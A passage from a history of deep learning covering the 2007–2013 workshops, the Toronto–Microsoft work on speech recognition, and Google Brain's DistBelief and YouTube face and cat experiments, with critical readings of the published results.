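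No theorem predicted that large networks would fail, so LeCun's claim that "when empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong" does not quite describe the situation either. Researchers only lacked a proof that such networks would succeed, which was a poor reason to ignore a method that already worked on large image tasks. But the talk contained no good reason for someone with a few hundred patient records to switch to large networks.

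LeCun was still making the argument ten years later, when deep learning was the dominant method. Ali Rahimi had compared the field's practice to alchemy in an award talk at NIPS, because researchers used many techniques without understanding why they worked. LeCun answered in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that Rahimi's attitude had made the field abandon neural networks for over ten years. By then nobody doubted that the networks worked, but a kernel researcher could have made much the same complaint as Rahimi in Whistler.

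### Who organised the later workshops

The next general workshop, Learning Feature Hierarchies, was held on 18 June 2009 at ICML in Montreal. Its organisers were Kai Yu of NEC Laboratories America (listed first), Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Toronto, Bengio, and LeCun. They wanted to discuss new models, better optimisation, links with biology and practical applications. They also put the relationship between deep learning and kernel methods on the agenda, a friendlier approach than LeCun's in 2007.

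Yu was the first organiser from a company, but NEC was already contributing a good share of the research. LeCun had worked at its Princeton laboratory for eighteen months before he moved to New York University in 2003. The reading list for the 2009 workshop included 14 papers from the previous year and a half. Four of them, covering language as well as images, had authors at NEC.

That December NIPS hosted a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition, which brought in Microsoft. The general workshop returned to NIPS in December 2010, this time in the official programme, as Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning. The call for participation, NIPS's *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning Workshop* (2010), lists six organisers at five universities:

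| Organiser | Employer in 2010 | Earlier connection |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Toronto | Director of the CIFAR programme |
| Yoshua Bengio | Montreal | Early CIFAR member |
| Yann LeCun | New York University | Early CIFAR member |
| Andrew Ng | Stanford | Early CIFAR member |
| Marc'Aurelio Ranzato | Toronto | LeCun's former student |
| Honglak Lee | Michigan | Ng's former student |

Stanford and Michigan were newly represented, but all six organizers came from the CIFAR circle or had trained with someone in it. The field was growing mostly because students finished their doctorates and took the subject to new employers. None of the six was a company researcher, although Yu spoke on the panel. Companies did not steadily take over running these meetings.

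The organisers did try to reach other researchers, advertising on a mailing list for people who worked on uncertainty and probabilistic models and inviting panellists from computer vision and neuroscience. That workshop received 30 papers and had more than 150 attendees, according to NeurIPS's *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, the description of the 2011 workshop. The description began as a proposal to the conference, so the proposers had a reason to make the earlier workshop sound good, but the workshop chairs could have checked these specific numbers.

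The 2011 proposal also shows how much the group's position had changed in four years. The organisers planned to issue their call for papers at the end of August and asked for a Friday, if possible, so they could arrange a dinner.

The series continued at NIPS in December 2012, when Bengio organised the workshop with James Bergstra, a former Montreal student, and Quoc Le, a Stanford student who had also worked at Google. ICML's workshops became more specialised. One in 2011 covered learning for speech and images. In 2013 Ian Goodfellow and Bengio, both of Montreal, and Dumitru Erhan of Google organised a workshop around three contests, including one on recognising facial expressions.

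### What researchers still disagreed about in 2010

The 2010 panel brought together Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Ng and Yu with Tomaso Poggio, who studied models of the visual cortex, and Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher. In an interview for *Machine Learning*, Hinton named Malik among the group's "most vigorous opponents" and said that Malik had conceded the point after the results of 2012.

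An attendee described the discussion in a blog post titled *NIPS 2010*. Malik argued for what he called hyper-supervision, giving the program far more information about each training image than the name of the object in it. Vision researchers often marked an object with a rectangle, which Malik thought was about as helpful as teaching a language from a list of sentences. He wanted precise labels along with clues from depth and movement. The workshop's title reflected nearly the opposite hope, that a program could learn good features from unlabeled images.

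LeCun said that progress on images would need models with more structure than weighted sums of features. The panel broadly agreed that deep learning researchers had concentrated too much on classification. They were still sorting pictures into a few classes with many examples of each, while much of computer vision had moved on to harder tasks such as segmentation, in which a program marks the region each object occupies.

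According to its official abstract, the NIPS workshop *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning* would also discuss whether and why hierarchical systems were beneficial. This was a surprisingly basic question for a deep learning workshop to leave open, but two of the organisers, Lee and Ng, had just produced evidence with Adam Coates that made it hard to avoid.

Coates and colleagues compared several ways of learning a single layer of features without labels. Their program took small patches from images, learned a set of typical patterns, and recorded where in each image those patterns occurred. A linear support vector machine then used this record to classify the image. They tested the methods on NORB and CIFAR-10, two image collections that deep learning researchers often used. K-means, a decades-old method that groups similar patches, gave the best results, which were better than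 those deep networks had achieved.

Good results from a single layer showed that some of the improvement credited to depth came from other choices, such as the number of features and how densely the program sampled each image. They did not show that further layers were useless, and the images were small, so the same blogger overstated the case by subtitling a second *NIPS 2010* post "The Deep Learning Killer". But the result was serious, and in 2011 the organisers listed both the need for hierarchies and "critiques of deep learning" as panel topics.

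The group's confidence in unlabelled data held up less well than its confidence in depth. LeCun told Mitchell that he, Hinton, Bengio and Ng had all been "obsessed with" unsupervised learning because they thought very deep networks could not be trained without it. Such networks turned out to be trainable without it, given better hidden units and a few other changes. Cireşan and his colleagues had published good evidence of this in 2010, the year the workshop added unsupervised learning to its title. A close group of researchers can keep an unpopular idea alive, though its members may also keep working on the same mistaken assumption. *Deep Learning*, the description of the December 2013 NIPS workshop by Bengio, Larochelle and colleagues, no longer had "unsupervised feature learning" in its title.

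### What a workshop could and could not do

A workshop gave researchers in a young field a deadline to work towards. A student who wanted to present work in Whistler in 2010 had to submit it by 15 October and would have an answer three weeks later. Newcomers could learn from the 2009 reading list what to read first, which was otherwise hard to work out because the papers were scattered across journals and conferences on vision, language and neuroscience. Students who presented posters also met professors who might hire them.

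Workshop discussions could also have lasting results. According to Marginally Interesting, a debate at the 2006 workshop on open-source software about why researchers got so little credit for writing software led to a position paper and then to a special section for software in a leading journal.

LeCun claims a larger effect for the 2007 meeting. He told Mitchell that conferences had mostly rejected the group's papers before it because nobody wanted to hear about neural networks. Afterwards, he said, enough researchers were interested that submissions to NIPS and ICML reached reviewers who understood them. His claim about rejections is overstated, since NIPS had accepted papers on pre-training from both Bengio's group and LeCun's in 2006. His claim about reviewers is more plausible, and he supports it with a good example from a field where the group had held no such workshops.

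In late 2011 his group submitted a paper to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, on a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belonged to. By his account, the network's results matched or beat the best available, and it ran fifty times faster than its nearest competitor. All three reviews were very negative, and one reviewer asked why anyone would learn features that could be designed by hand. ICML accepted the paper in 2012. ICML reviewers had always been more used to learning methods, so the workshops don't fully explain the different outcome, but the contrast suggests that reviewers' familiarity with such methods affected their decisions.

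Workshops could not offer a publication with full standing. In 2007 the co-chairs said they might invite selected workshops to contribute to a book series, and the 2011 organisers planned to put papers online. Neither would help a student looking for a job as much as a conference paper. Coates, Lee and Ng published their single-layer study at another conference, AISTATS, in 2011.

This became more awkward as the workshops grew. In 2007 the co-chairs wanted at least half of each workshop's time kept for questions, discussion and breaks. By 2010 the deep learning organisers were asking for unpublished papers of up to eight pages in NIPS format, and hiding authors' names from reviewers. Authors were doing most of the work of a conference submission without getting a conference publication. In 2013 Bengio and LeCun started ICLR, a conference dedicated to the subject.

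## Speech recognition: the 2009 workshop and the collaboration between Microsoft and Toronto

By the end of 2012, researchers at Microsoft, IBM and Google had built speech recognisers in which a deep neural network replaced a central component. These recognisers made fewer errors than the companies' existing systems. The work began with a NIPS workshop in December 2009 and a collaboration between Microsoft Research and Hinton's group in Toronto.

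### How speech recognisers worked in 2009

A speech recogniser of the time cut a recording into overlapping frames, each about 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the one before. It reduced each frame to a few dozen numbers describing the strength of the sound at different frequencies and how that strength was changing. It then had to find the words most likely to have produced those numbers.

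People speak at different speeds, and hidden Markov models handle this well. Such a model represents each phone, or basic speech sound, as a short chain of states, usually three. At every frame the model either stays in the same state or moves to the next, each with a fixed probability, so a drawn-out vowel just means more frames in the same states. A Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of bell-shaped curves, estimated how likely a given frame was for a given state. A language model estimated how likely the words themselves were. A search program called the decoder looked for the words w and the states q₁, q₂, … that gave the highest value of

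p(w) × Πₜ p(qₜ | qₜ₋₁) p(xₜ | qₜ)

where xₜ is the frame at time t.

The neural network replaced only the Gaussian mixtures, which supplied p(xₜ | qₜ). It took in a window of neighbouring frames, often 11, and gave a probability for every possible state of the middle one. This is p(qₜ | xₜ), the reverse of what the decoder needs, but Bayes' rule converts it:

p(xₜ | qₜ) = p(qₜ | xₜ) p(xₜ) / p(qₜ)

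The program can ignore p(xₜ), which is the same whatever the words are, and can estimate p(qₜ) by counting how often each state occurs in the training data.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, used a sphere to explain a known weakness of Gaussian mixtures. A suitable formula can describe points near the sphere's surface with a few numbers, but a mixture needs a great many bell-shaped curves to cover it. Speech may be similar, because a speaker controls only a fairly small number of movements. The mixtures also worked best when their inputs were nearly independent, so giving them several neighbouring frames at once helped little.

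The combination of neural networks and hidden Markov models was already about twenty years old. In Microsoft Research's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, Dong Yu explained that it had lost to Gaussian mixtures because researchers found a way to train the mixtures to discriminate better between sounds, after which they did better on large vocabularies. The mixtures were also much easier to train on many computers at once.

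### The workshop and the first results on TIMIT

Li Deng of Microsoft Research had worked on neural networks for speech in the early 1990s and then moved to models of how the vocal tract passes from one sound to the next. One of these, the hidden trajectory model, recognised phones well, but decoding with it required too much computation for Microsoft to ship it. Deng (2014), in *Industrial Impact of Deep Learning*, called this "very frustrating". The deep belief network was also a generative model with several layers, but inferring the states of its hidden units was fast.

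Hinton visited Microsoft in 2009, and the two groups settled on three shortcuts, which Deng calls kluges. They stopped modelling the movement of the vocal tract and gave the network a longer window of frames instead. They ran the model from sounds to phones, the reverse of Deng's earlier model. They also used a deep belief network to set the initial weights, because deep networks were hard to train.

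Deng, Yu and Hinton organised the workshop in Whistler in December 2009. Its description, NeurIPS's *Deep Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications*, reported "virtually no effective communication" between machine learning and speech researchers, even though both groups wanted deeper models. It listed hidden dynamic models, which Deng had worked on, among the earlier attempts at depth, so the organisers were not thinking only of neural networks.

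Deng's slides also contain two replies from people invited to the workshop. One person did not think it was worth flying to Vancouver for. The other called the approach a crazy idea, saying that sound waves are nothing like image pixels. Deng showed these replies in 2014, when they made a good story in hindsight, and did not name the senders. They are still believable, because many speech researchers had tried neural networks and given them up.

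The Toronto students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl presented more encouraging results. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, they and Hinton tested their method on TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences with about three hours of training speech. TIMIT was small enough for them to try many variations. The task was to recognise phones, where a language model helps much less than with words, so the results depended mostly on how well the program recognised the sounds.

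They tried networks with one to eight hidden layers. A second layer helped considerably, but after the fourth the test error stayed between 23% and 24%. Their best network reached 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result they listed. However, they chose that network by its test error. Among the networks in their tables, the one with the lowest error on the separate development data had a test error of 23.5%, which would reduce the improvement from 1.4 points to 0.9. An IBM group achieved a similar improvement on TIMIT at about the same time, using existing techniques from large-vocabulary recognition.

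Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, later described the results as "only slightly superior" to the hidden trajectory model and said the method relied on "a lot of intuitive guesses". That seems a fair assessment of the state of the work in 2009.

Microsoft's researchers were more interested in the kinds of mistakes the network made. It did worse than the hidden trajectory model on short vowels, because a window of 11 frames took in too much of the neighbouring sounds, but substantially better on most other phones. It also needed much less computation to run. These advantages gave the researchers a reason to continue, which the overall error rate had not.

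Ng's group was also trying deep belief networks on sound. At the main NIPS conference the same month, the group presented *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks* (Lee, Pham and colleagues, 2009), which reported that features learned from unlabelled speech corresponded to phones. On TIMIT, they classified phones whose boundaries were already known, which is easier than recognising a whole sentence.

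### The students at Microsoft, IBM and Google

According to University of Toronto Magazine, the workshop drew Microsoft's attention to Mohamed and Dahl, and the company invited both to work there as interns. Microsoft was already interested before the workshop, since two of its researchers had organised it with the students' supervisor. But the internships may well have followed from what the students showed at the workshop.

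Dahl arrived in June 2010 and worked with Yu, Deng and Alex Acero on recordings from Bing's mobile voice search, in which people asked for businesses and places. The recordings were much harder to recognize than TIMIT, with background noise, music, accents and hesitations, and a vocabulary of 65,000 words. In *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) trained their systems on 24 hours of speech and counted a query as correct only if every word was right. The best Gaussian mixture system got 63.8% of the test queries right, and their best network got 69.6%.

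On the development data, the Gaussian system scored 65.5%, while a pre-trained network with three hidden layers, whose outputs were the states of single phones as in the TIMIT work, reached only 64.2%. The Toronto method would therefore have done worse than Microsoft's existing system if the researchers had used it unchanged.

The improvement came from using a finer set of outputs, taken from Microsoft's own recognisers. The sound of a phone depends on its neighbours, so large recognisers used a separate model for each phone in each context. To keep the number manageable, engineers merged similar states into groups called senones. This system had 761 of them. A network with one hidden layer, no pre-training and senones as its outputs scored 68.0%, already better than the Gaussian system. Five pre-trained layers raised this to 70.3%, and more accurate training labels raised it to 71.8%.

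Dahl and his co-authors also checked whether depth mattered or only size. They trained a single layer of about 16,000 units, which had slightly more weights than the five-layer network, and it reached 68.6%. Depth itself therefore helped on this task, though it helped less than using senones did.

Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, then applied the same recipe to Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations that speech researchers had long used to compare systems. They had 309 hours of training speech and more than 9,000 senones. These are their results on one of the two test sets, all for programs that made a single pass through each recording without adapting to the speaker:

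| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| One hidden layer, one frame at a time | 29.4% |
| One hidden layer, with ten neighbouring frames | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 19.6% |
| Seven hidden layers, improved labels | 18.6% |
| The same, with the smallest weights removed | 18.5% |

The seven-layer network had about as many weights as the single-layer network above it, but its error rate was six points lower, which is good evidence that depth helped. Its final error rate also about matched that of a Gaussian system that combined several passes, adapted to each speaker and was trained on 2,000 hours of speech. Other laboratories could use Switchboard, whereas the Bing recordings belonged to Microsoft, so this result was much harder for sceptics to dismiss.

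Mohamed also worked at IBM, and in 2011 he and Dahl published a study with its speech group in which they gave a deep network IBM's own speaker-adapted features. Navdeep Jaitly, another Toronto doctoral student, went to Google. In *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) used about 5,800 hours of voice search and dictation. Most of it had no human transcripts, so they used transcripts from Google's existing recogniser and kept those with high confidence scores. The word error rate fell from 16.0% to 12.3%.

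Established researchers moved between companies too. Patrick Nguyen prepared the voice search data for Dahl's study while at Microsoft, left for Google in 2010 and became one of Jaitly's co-authors.

### Why adoption was cheap

Senones improved accuracy, but Microsoft first chose them to protect its very large investment in decoder software, according to Deng's history of the work, *Deep learning: from speech recognition to language and multimodal processing* (2016). A network that produced a probability for each senone gave the decoder the kind of number it already took as input, so the pronunciation dictionary, the language model and the search stayed the same. Dahl and his colleagues wrote that the change needed "only minimal modifications to an existing" system.

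A company could therefore try the network without committing to it. Its engineers could run both versions on the same recordings, compare the errors and go back to the old version if the results were disappointing. They needed the old system anyway, to label each frame of the training data with its senone.

Deep networks could be too slow at recognising speech, since they use nearly all their weights on every frame. One recogniser took 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech. Hinton and colleagues report that storing the weights less precisely and using fast instructions on ordinary processors cut this to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy. Training was still slow, with one pass through Google's voice search data taking about 321 hours on a single graphics processor. This was one of the problems Google's distributed training system would address.

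### The declining importance of pre-training

Layer-by-layer pre-training on unlabelled data had become the CIFAR group's common subject in 2006. In 2010, Dahl and his co-authors expected it to "become even more important" as networks got deeper. In their tests, pre-training made almost no difference with one hidden layer and added 1.3 points with two. Their prediction was reasonable, but they did not test it, because they never trained the deeper networks without pre-training.

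Results from larger data sets weakened the case for pre-training. In *Roles of Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Deng and Dahl (2010) compared adding unlabelled speech with adding labelled speech. Extra unlabelled speech for pre-training raised accuracy on voice search from 69.6% to 69.8%, while the same amount of extra labelled speech raised it to 71.7%. On Switchboard, pre-training reduced the word error rate by less than one point. The benefit was even smaller with five or more hidden layers, although Dahl and his colleagues had expected it to be larger.

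By 2013 Deng and colleagues had explained that, with plenty of labelled data, pre-training mainly gave the initial weights roughly the right scale. Backpropagation carries the error signal back through the layers, and badly scaled weights make it shrink or grow at each one. If every layer halved the signal, less than 1% would be left after seven layers, and the early layers would hardly learn. Carefully choosing the scale of the random initial weights solves most of this problem with far less effort than pre-training.

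Another alternative was to train a network with one hidden layer on the labels, insert a second layer, train again, and keep adding layers like this. It worked nearly as well as pre-training on unlabelled speech, although pre-training on labels had done noticeably worse in Montreal's 2006 tests on digits.

Deng credits much of this finding to analyses at Microsoft in 2010, but universities also contributed. Cireşan and his colleagues had trained deep networks on digits from random weights that year, and Xavier Glorot and Bengio in Montreal had studied how to scale the initial weights. With hundreds or thousands of hours of labelled speech, the speech groups could add evidence from tasks of commercial size. Pre-training was still somewhat useful where labels were scarce, and Hinton and colleagues expected it to help more with languages that had little transcribed speech.

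On Switchboard, then, depth had helped with little contribution from pre-training. Hinton and colleagues concluded that most of the gain in speech came from the neighbouring frames and the senones, and Deng and colleagues wrote that the success came largely from backpropagation in "rather standard" networks. On TIMIT, a six-layer network had 22.4% error with pre-training and 23.4% without it, so even without pre-training it would have beaten the best earlier result in the 2009 paper. Pre-training still deserves credit for getting people to try deep networks, because before 2009 few speech researchers had reason to spend days training one.

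### The paper by four groups

The 2012 overview by Hinton and colleagues had eleven authors: four from Toronto, three from Google, two from Microsoft and two from IBM. It appeared in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, which engineers throughout the field read, and described the training method in enough detail for another laboratory to try it. The three companies also published their error rates side by side:

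| Task | Company | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search (whole queries) | Microsoft | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Switchboard | Microsoft | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Voice search and dictation | Google | 5,870 | 16.0% (trained on much more speech) | 12.3% |
| YouTube | Google | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

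Deng has often said that the advantage of deep networks grew with the amount of data. This holds for the three tasks he compares, TIMIT, voice search and Switchboard, but the pattern is much weaker across this table. Deep networks cut errors by about a third on Switchboard but by only 9% on YouTube, which had over four times as much training speech. One likely reason is that the Gaussian systems for YouTube and broadcast news adapted to individual speakers, which made them harder to beat.

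The companies published this together even though they were competitors. None of them could have kept the basic method to itself, because it had come from a university and was already public. Toronto students had also worked with all three companies, and presumably needed publications for their doctorates. The companies did not share their recordings or decoders, which were harder to copy than a training recipe. Outsiders could repeat the work on Switchboard but not on Bing or Google queries. Publishing also did not rule out patents. The overview describes the method of adding layers one at a time with labels, and cites a patent application that Microsoft researchers had filed on it in November 2011.

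The paper is less useful as an independent judgement of the method, because all four groups had invested in deep networks and the subtitle presents the article as their shared views. But the groups did include results unfavourable to their original approach, such as the small benefit of pre-training, and they called the difficulty of training on large clusters the biggest disadvantage of deep networks.

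### Whether the collaboration was decisive

Deng has described the collaboration as "well-timed" and central to bringing deep networks into the speech industry. In the abstract of a 2016 talk, *Seven Years of Deep Speech Recognition Revolution*, he wrote that the workshop and the collaboration "ignited the spark" and that large-scale deployment began within 18 months. The published research at Microsoft and IBM roughly fits that schedule, but Jaitly and his Google co-authors presented their results in September 2012, almost three years after the workshop.

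Deng, one of the main participants, credits graphics processors as well as the collaboration. Nvidia had released a general programming library for these processors by 2008. Dahl's best voice search network took about four days to train on one graphics processor, which he found was about 30 times faster than an ordinary processor. On an ordinary processor, the same experiment would have taken around four months, too long for an internship. Dahl and Jaitly both used CUDAMat, a program for graphics processors that Volodymyr Mnih had written at Toronto.

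Public money had paid for much of the rest. Deng notes that government support since the 1980s had made speech researchers aware of the value of labelled data, and that they had collected more of it than any other discipline. The American defence research agency DARPA had also supported work on neural network features and hidden trajectory models between 2001 and 2004. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied the Switchboard test in the table above. Because this common test already existed, Microsoft could measure a fall in error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% and convince other laboratories that it was real.

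With the data and hardware in place, some speech group would probably have returned to neural networks within a few years. Even a network with two hidden layers and no pre-training could beat a strong Gaussian system once its outputs were senones, which speech researchers had known about since the early 1990s. The collaboration probably brought that return forward by combining Toronto's knowledge of how to train deep networks with Microsoft's knowledge of which outputs a large recogniser needed. The voice search results are the best evidence for this, because the Toronto design did worse than Microsoft's Gaussian system until the researchers changed its outputs.

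## Google Brain: a deep learning group built inside a company

Microsoft and IBM adopted deep networks through their existing speech groups. Google did too, but in 2011 it also started a group devoted entirely to large neural networks. The group, which became known as Google Brain, began as a part-time project, and one of its founders was a Stanford professor.

### How the project began

Andrew Ng, an early CIFAR member, was consulting for Google when he helped start Project Marvin, an experiment with neural networks. Google X, the company laboratory behind the self-driving car, funded it. Ng told Jeff Dean about the project when they met in an office kitchen in early 2011 (Lewis-Kraus, 2016, *The Great A.I. Awakening*). Dean had worked on much of the core software beneath Google's services, and on neural networks as an undergraduate in 1990. He gave the project his "20 percent", the share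 of working time that Google employees could spend outside their main jobs. Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience, joined soon afterwards.

Quoc Le, one of Ng's doctoral students, arrived late that spring as the first intern. He had read Hinton's papers in 2006 in Tübingen, where Corfield also worked. At Google he continued his dissertation research, so his work for the company was largely the same as his work for the university. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who had helped organise the 2010 NIPS workshop while at Toronto, also joined Google.

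Google wanted to depend less on labelled data. It announced the group's first results in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (Dean and Ng, 2012). Dean and Ng explained that a program to tell cars from motorcycles would normally need tens of thousands of pictures that were already labelled, whereas unlabelled pictures were plentiful. They also suspected that existing networks, most of which had 1 to 10 million connections, were too small.

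The university researchers gained computers, engineers and data at Google. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Peter Norvig, a director of research at the company, explained its success in hiring academics this way, and joked that it happened to have a copy of the Web sitting around. Norvig was speaking for Google, but the work Le and Ng did there fits his explanation.

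The group later moved from Google X to the part of the company that ran its search business, but sources disagree about when. *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), a New York Times article from June 2012, reported that the move had already happened, while *Brain*, X's own later history, dates it to late 2012. The newspaper is probably right about the work itself, since its information came from Google's scientists at the time, though a formal transfer may have come later. The group still had fewer than ten people when it moved. Ng left in its second year, around the time Hinton came for a summer, and later led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu.

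Bell Labs, NEC and Microsoft invested in this approach to AI before Google did, although Lewis-Kraus calls Google Brain the first major commercial institution to do so. Google's group was unusual mainly for the amount of computing it could use.

### What the network learned from YouTube

The group posted its best-known paper in December 2011 and presented it at ICML in Edinburgh the following June. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could learn to detect faces if nobody told it which pictures contained one. They took one colour frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and reduced it to 200 by 200 pixels. Most deep learning experiments at the time used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

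Their network was an autoencoder with three stages. In each stage, one layer detected patterns in small patches, a second pooled neighbouring results so that a pattern could shift slightly without changing the output, and a third evened out differences in contrast. Unlike a convolutional network, it had separate weights for every position in the picture. This was one reason it had about a billion weights, while other large networks had around 10 million.

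Training each stage meant finding the weights that made this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) )

The formula uses no labels, and xᵢ is a picture or the output of the stage below. W₁ turns xᵢ into features and W₂ rebuilds it from them, so the first term measures how much the copy differs from xᵢ. Hⱼ determines which features pooling unit j combines, and ε is a small constant. The second term penalises activity in the pooling units, which encourages the network to use few of them for each picture and to group similar features together. The researchers set λ, which balances the two terms, to 0.1.

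After training the network for three days on 1,000 machines, the researchers looked for a unit that responded to faces. Unlike the training, this step required labels. They showed the network 37,000 test pictures, of which 13,026 were faces, and recorded the output of every unit. For each unit they tried 20 cut-off values and counted how often an output above the cut-off coincided with a face. The best unit was right for 81.7% of the pictures. Always answering "no face" would have been right for 64.8%, so the unit made about half as many mistakes.

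The researchers chose the best of many units by its score on the test pictures, which makes the result look better than it is. But they chose the untrained network's best unit the same way, and it reached only 67.0%, so luck explains little of the difference. They also retrained the network after removing every training picture in which a standard face detector found a face. The best unit then scored 72.5%, which is good evidence that the original unit had become sensitive to faces because the training pictures included them.

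A network that has to rebuild pictures from a limited set of features benefits from having a feature for any pattern that recurs often, and faces are common on YouTube. "Learning to recognise faces" here means only that the network developed such a feature. The unit had no connection to the word "face" until the researchers searched for one that responded to faces. In the same way, they found a unit for human bodies, with an accuracy of 76.7%, and one for cats, which made the experiment famous but was the least accurate of the three, at 74.8%.

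### The ImageNet result

The paper also reported a more conventional test on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Le and his co-authors used a version with about 14 million pictures in 22,000 categories, many of them hard to tell apart. They added an output for each category to the trained network, then adjusted all the weights using the labels. The network named the right category for 15.8% of the pictures. The best earlier result they knew of, by Jason Weston and two co-authors in 2011, was 9.3%. That is a relative improvement of 70%, although the two groups had divided the pictures into training and test sets differently.

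Without pre-training on unlabelled pictures, the same network started from random weights and reached 13.6%. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement over Weston's result therefore came from training a very large network on labelled pictures in the ordinary way. Pre-training mattered more on an older version of ImageNet with 10,000 categories, where the network scored 19.2% with it and 16.1% without it, slightly below the best earlier result of 16.7%. The pre-training pictures came from both ImageNet and YouTube, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the YouTube frames.

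The case against pre-training was less clear here than in speech recognition, but the ImageNet results only modestly support the publicized claims about learning without labels.

### How DistBelief divided the work

A billion weights were too many for one machine to train in a reasonable time, so the group wrote a system called DistBelief. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, described it at NIPS in December 2012. DistBelief divided the work in two ways.

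First, it split a single network across many machines. One machine might hold the weights for the left side of the picture and another those for the centre. Since each unit took input from only a small patch, most of its inputs were on the same machine, and only results near the boundaries had to be sent between machines. In the YouTube experiment, one copy of the network occupied 169 machines.

Second, DistBelief trained several copies of the network at once on different pictures. The YouTube experiment used five copies, which took up 845 of its 1,000 machines. The copies shared one set of weights, stored on a group of machines called the parameter server. Each copy fetched the current weights, used 100 pictures to work out how they should change, and sent the changes back. The server applied them without waiting for the other copies.

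The copies therefore nearly always worked from slightly old weights. For example, one copy might fetch a weight of 0.50 and calculate that it should fall by 0.01, while another copy lowers it to 0.48. The server would still subtract 0.01 and store 0.47, even though a weight of 0.48 might not need to fall at all. Dean and colleagues acknowledged that there was "little theoretical grounding" for doing this when the error surface has more than one low point, but it worked very well. The method also meant that a slow or broken machine delayed only its own copy.

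They made training steadier by giving every weight its own step size, using an existing method called Adagrad. For weight i after K updates, the step size is

ηᵢ = γ / √(Σⱼ Δwᵢⱼ²)

where γ is a constant and the sum runs over the gradients the server has received for that weight in all K updates. A weight that has received large gradients therefore moves more cautiously from then on.

Splitting a network across machines sped up large networks more than small ones. A network with 1.7 billion weights ran more than 12 times faster on 81 machines. A speech network with 42 million weights ran only 2.2 times faster on eight machines, and adding more slowed it down. Running many copies of the speech network helped much more, and it reached the accuracy of a version trained on a graphics processor in less than a tenth of the time. But the researchers were trying to save time regardless of how many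 machines they used, and few universities could afford to do that.

### The newspapers and the companies

Markoff's article appeared in June 2012, the week of the ICML talk and about six months after the paper became public. Its headline gave the number of computers as 16,000, but there were 1,000, each with 16 processor cores. Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* repeated the number. Markoff's article also said that the system had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier efforts, but the improvement was 70%. It said that Google had turned the system loose on the internet, but the system had learned from a fixed set of pictures. X's history later included a worse mistake, that the training pictures were of cats, which would have made finding a cat unit unsurprising.

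Markoff reported the researchers' doubts. Ng called the comparison between the network's weights and the brain's synapses "loose and frankly awful", and said his gut feeling was that they did not yet have the right algorithm.

The article probably made deep learning better known to executives and the public than any paper had. Its effect on what companies did is less clear. Google had already moved the project closer to its products when the article appeared, so the publicity cannot explain that decision. Lewis-Kraus says the paper made the group famous and competitors then tried to catch up. By January 2014, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook were competing with Google for the same researchers, according to MIT Technology Review. However, those companies had also seen the speech results and the Toronto group's ImageNet win in the autumn of 2012, and both were stronger evidence that deep networks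 were useful.

*Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a post by a Google employee on the blog Educating Silicon, is the clearest record of someone changing their mind about neural networks. The writer had been cautiously optimistic about them since hearing Hinton speak in 2007. Now they thought the group's paper was more important in the long run than the self-driving car, though they noted that the system still failed about 85% of the time on ImageNet. In their view, computing power had become the main limit on machine learning, which it had not been when support vector machines dominated. If that was right, a company with Google's data centres would have an enormous advantage.

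### The same experiment on three machines

A year later, Ng's group at Stanford showed that Google's advantage in computing was smaller than it looked. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* ("COTS" stands for "commodity off-the-shelf"), Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained networks of more than a billion weights in a couple of days on three machines, each with four graphics processors. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) put the cost of Stanford's equipment at about $20,000 and Google's at $1 million, taking both figures from Wired.

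In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng had already proposed using graphics processors to train deep belief networks. The obstacle was moving data between processors. Coates and colleagues calculated that one processor could compute the changes to 250 million weights in milliseconds per picture, but that sending those weights to another machine over an ordinary network would take at least eight seconds. They bought much faster networking equipment and split one copy of the neural network across all the processors. The processors worked on the same 96 pictures at once, and none used old weights.

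They collected 10 million YouTube thumbnails and repeated the search for units that responded to particular objects. They also used all 16 of their machines to train a network with 11 billion weights in about three days.

| Best unit for | Guessing | Google, 1 billion weights | Stanford, 1.8 billion | Stanford, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 65% | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Bodies | 65% | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
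| Cats | 65% | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

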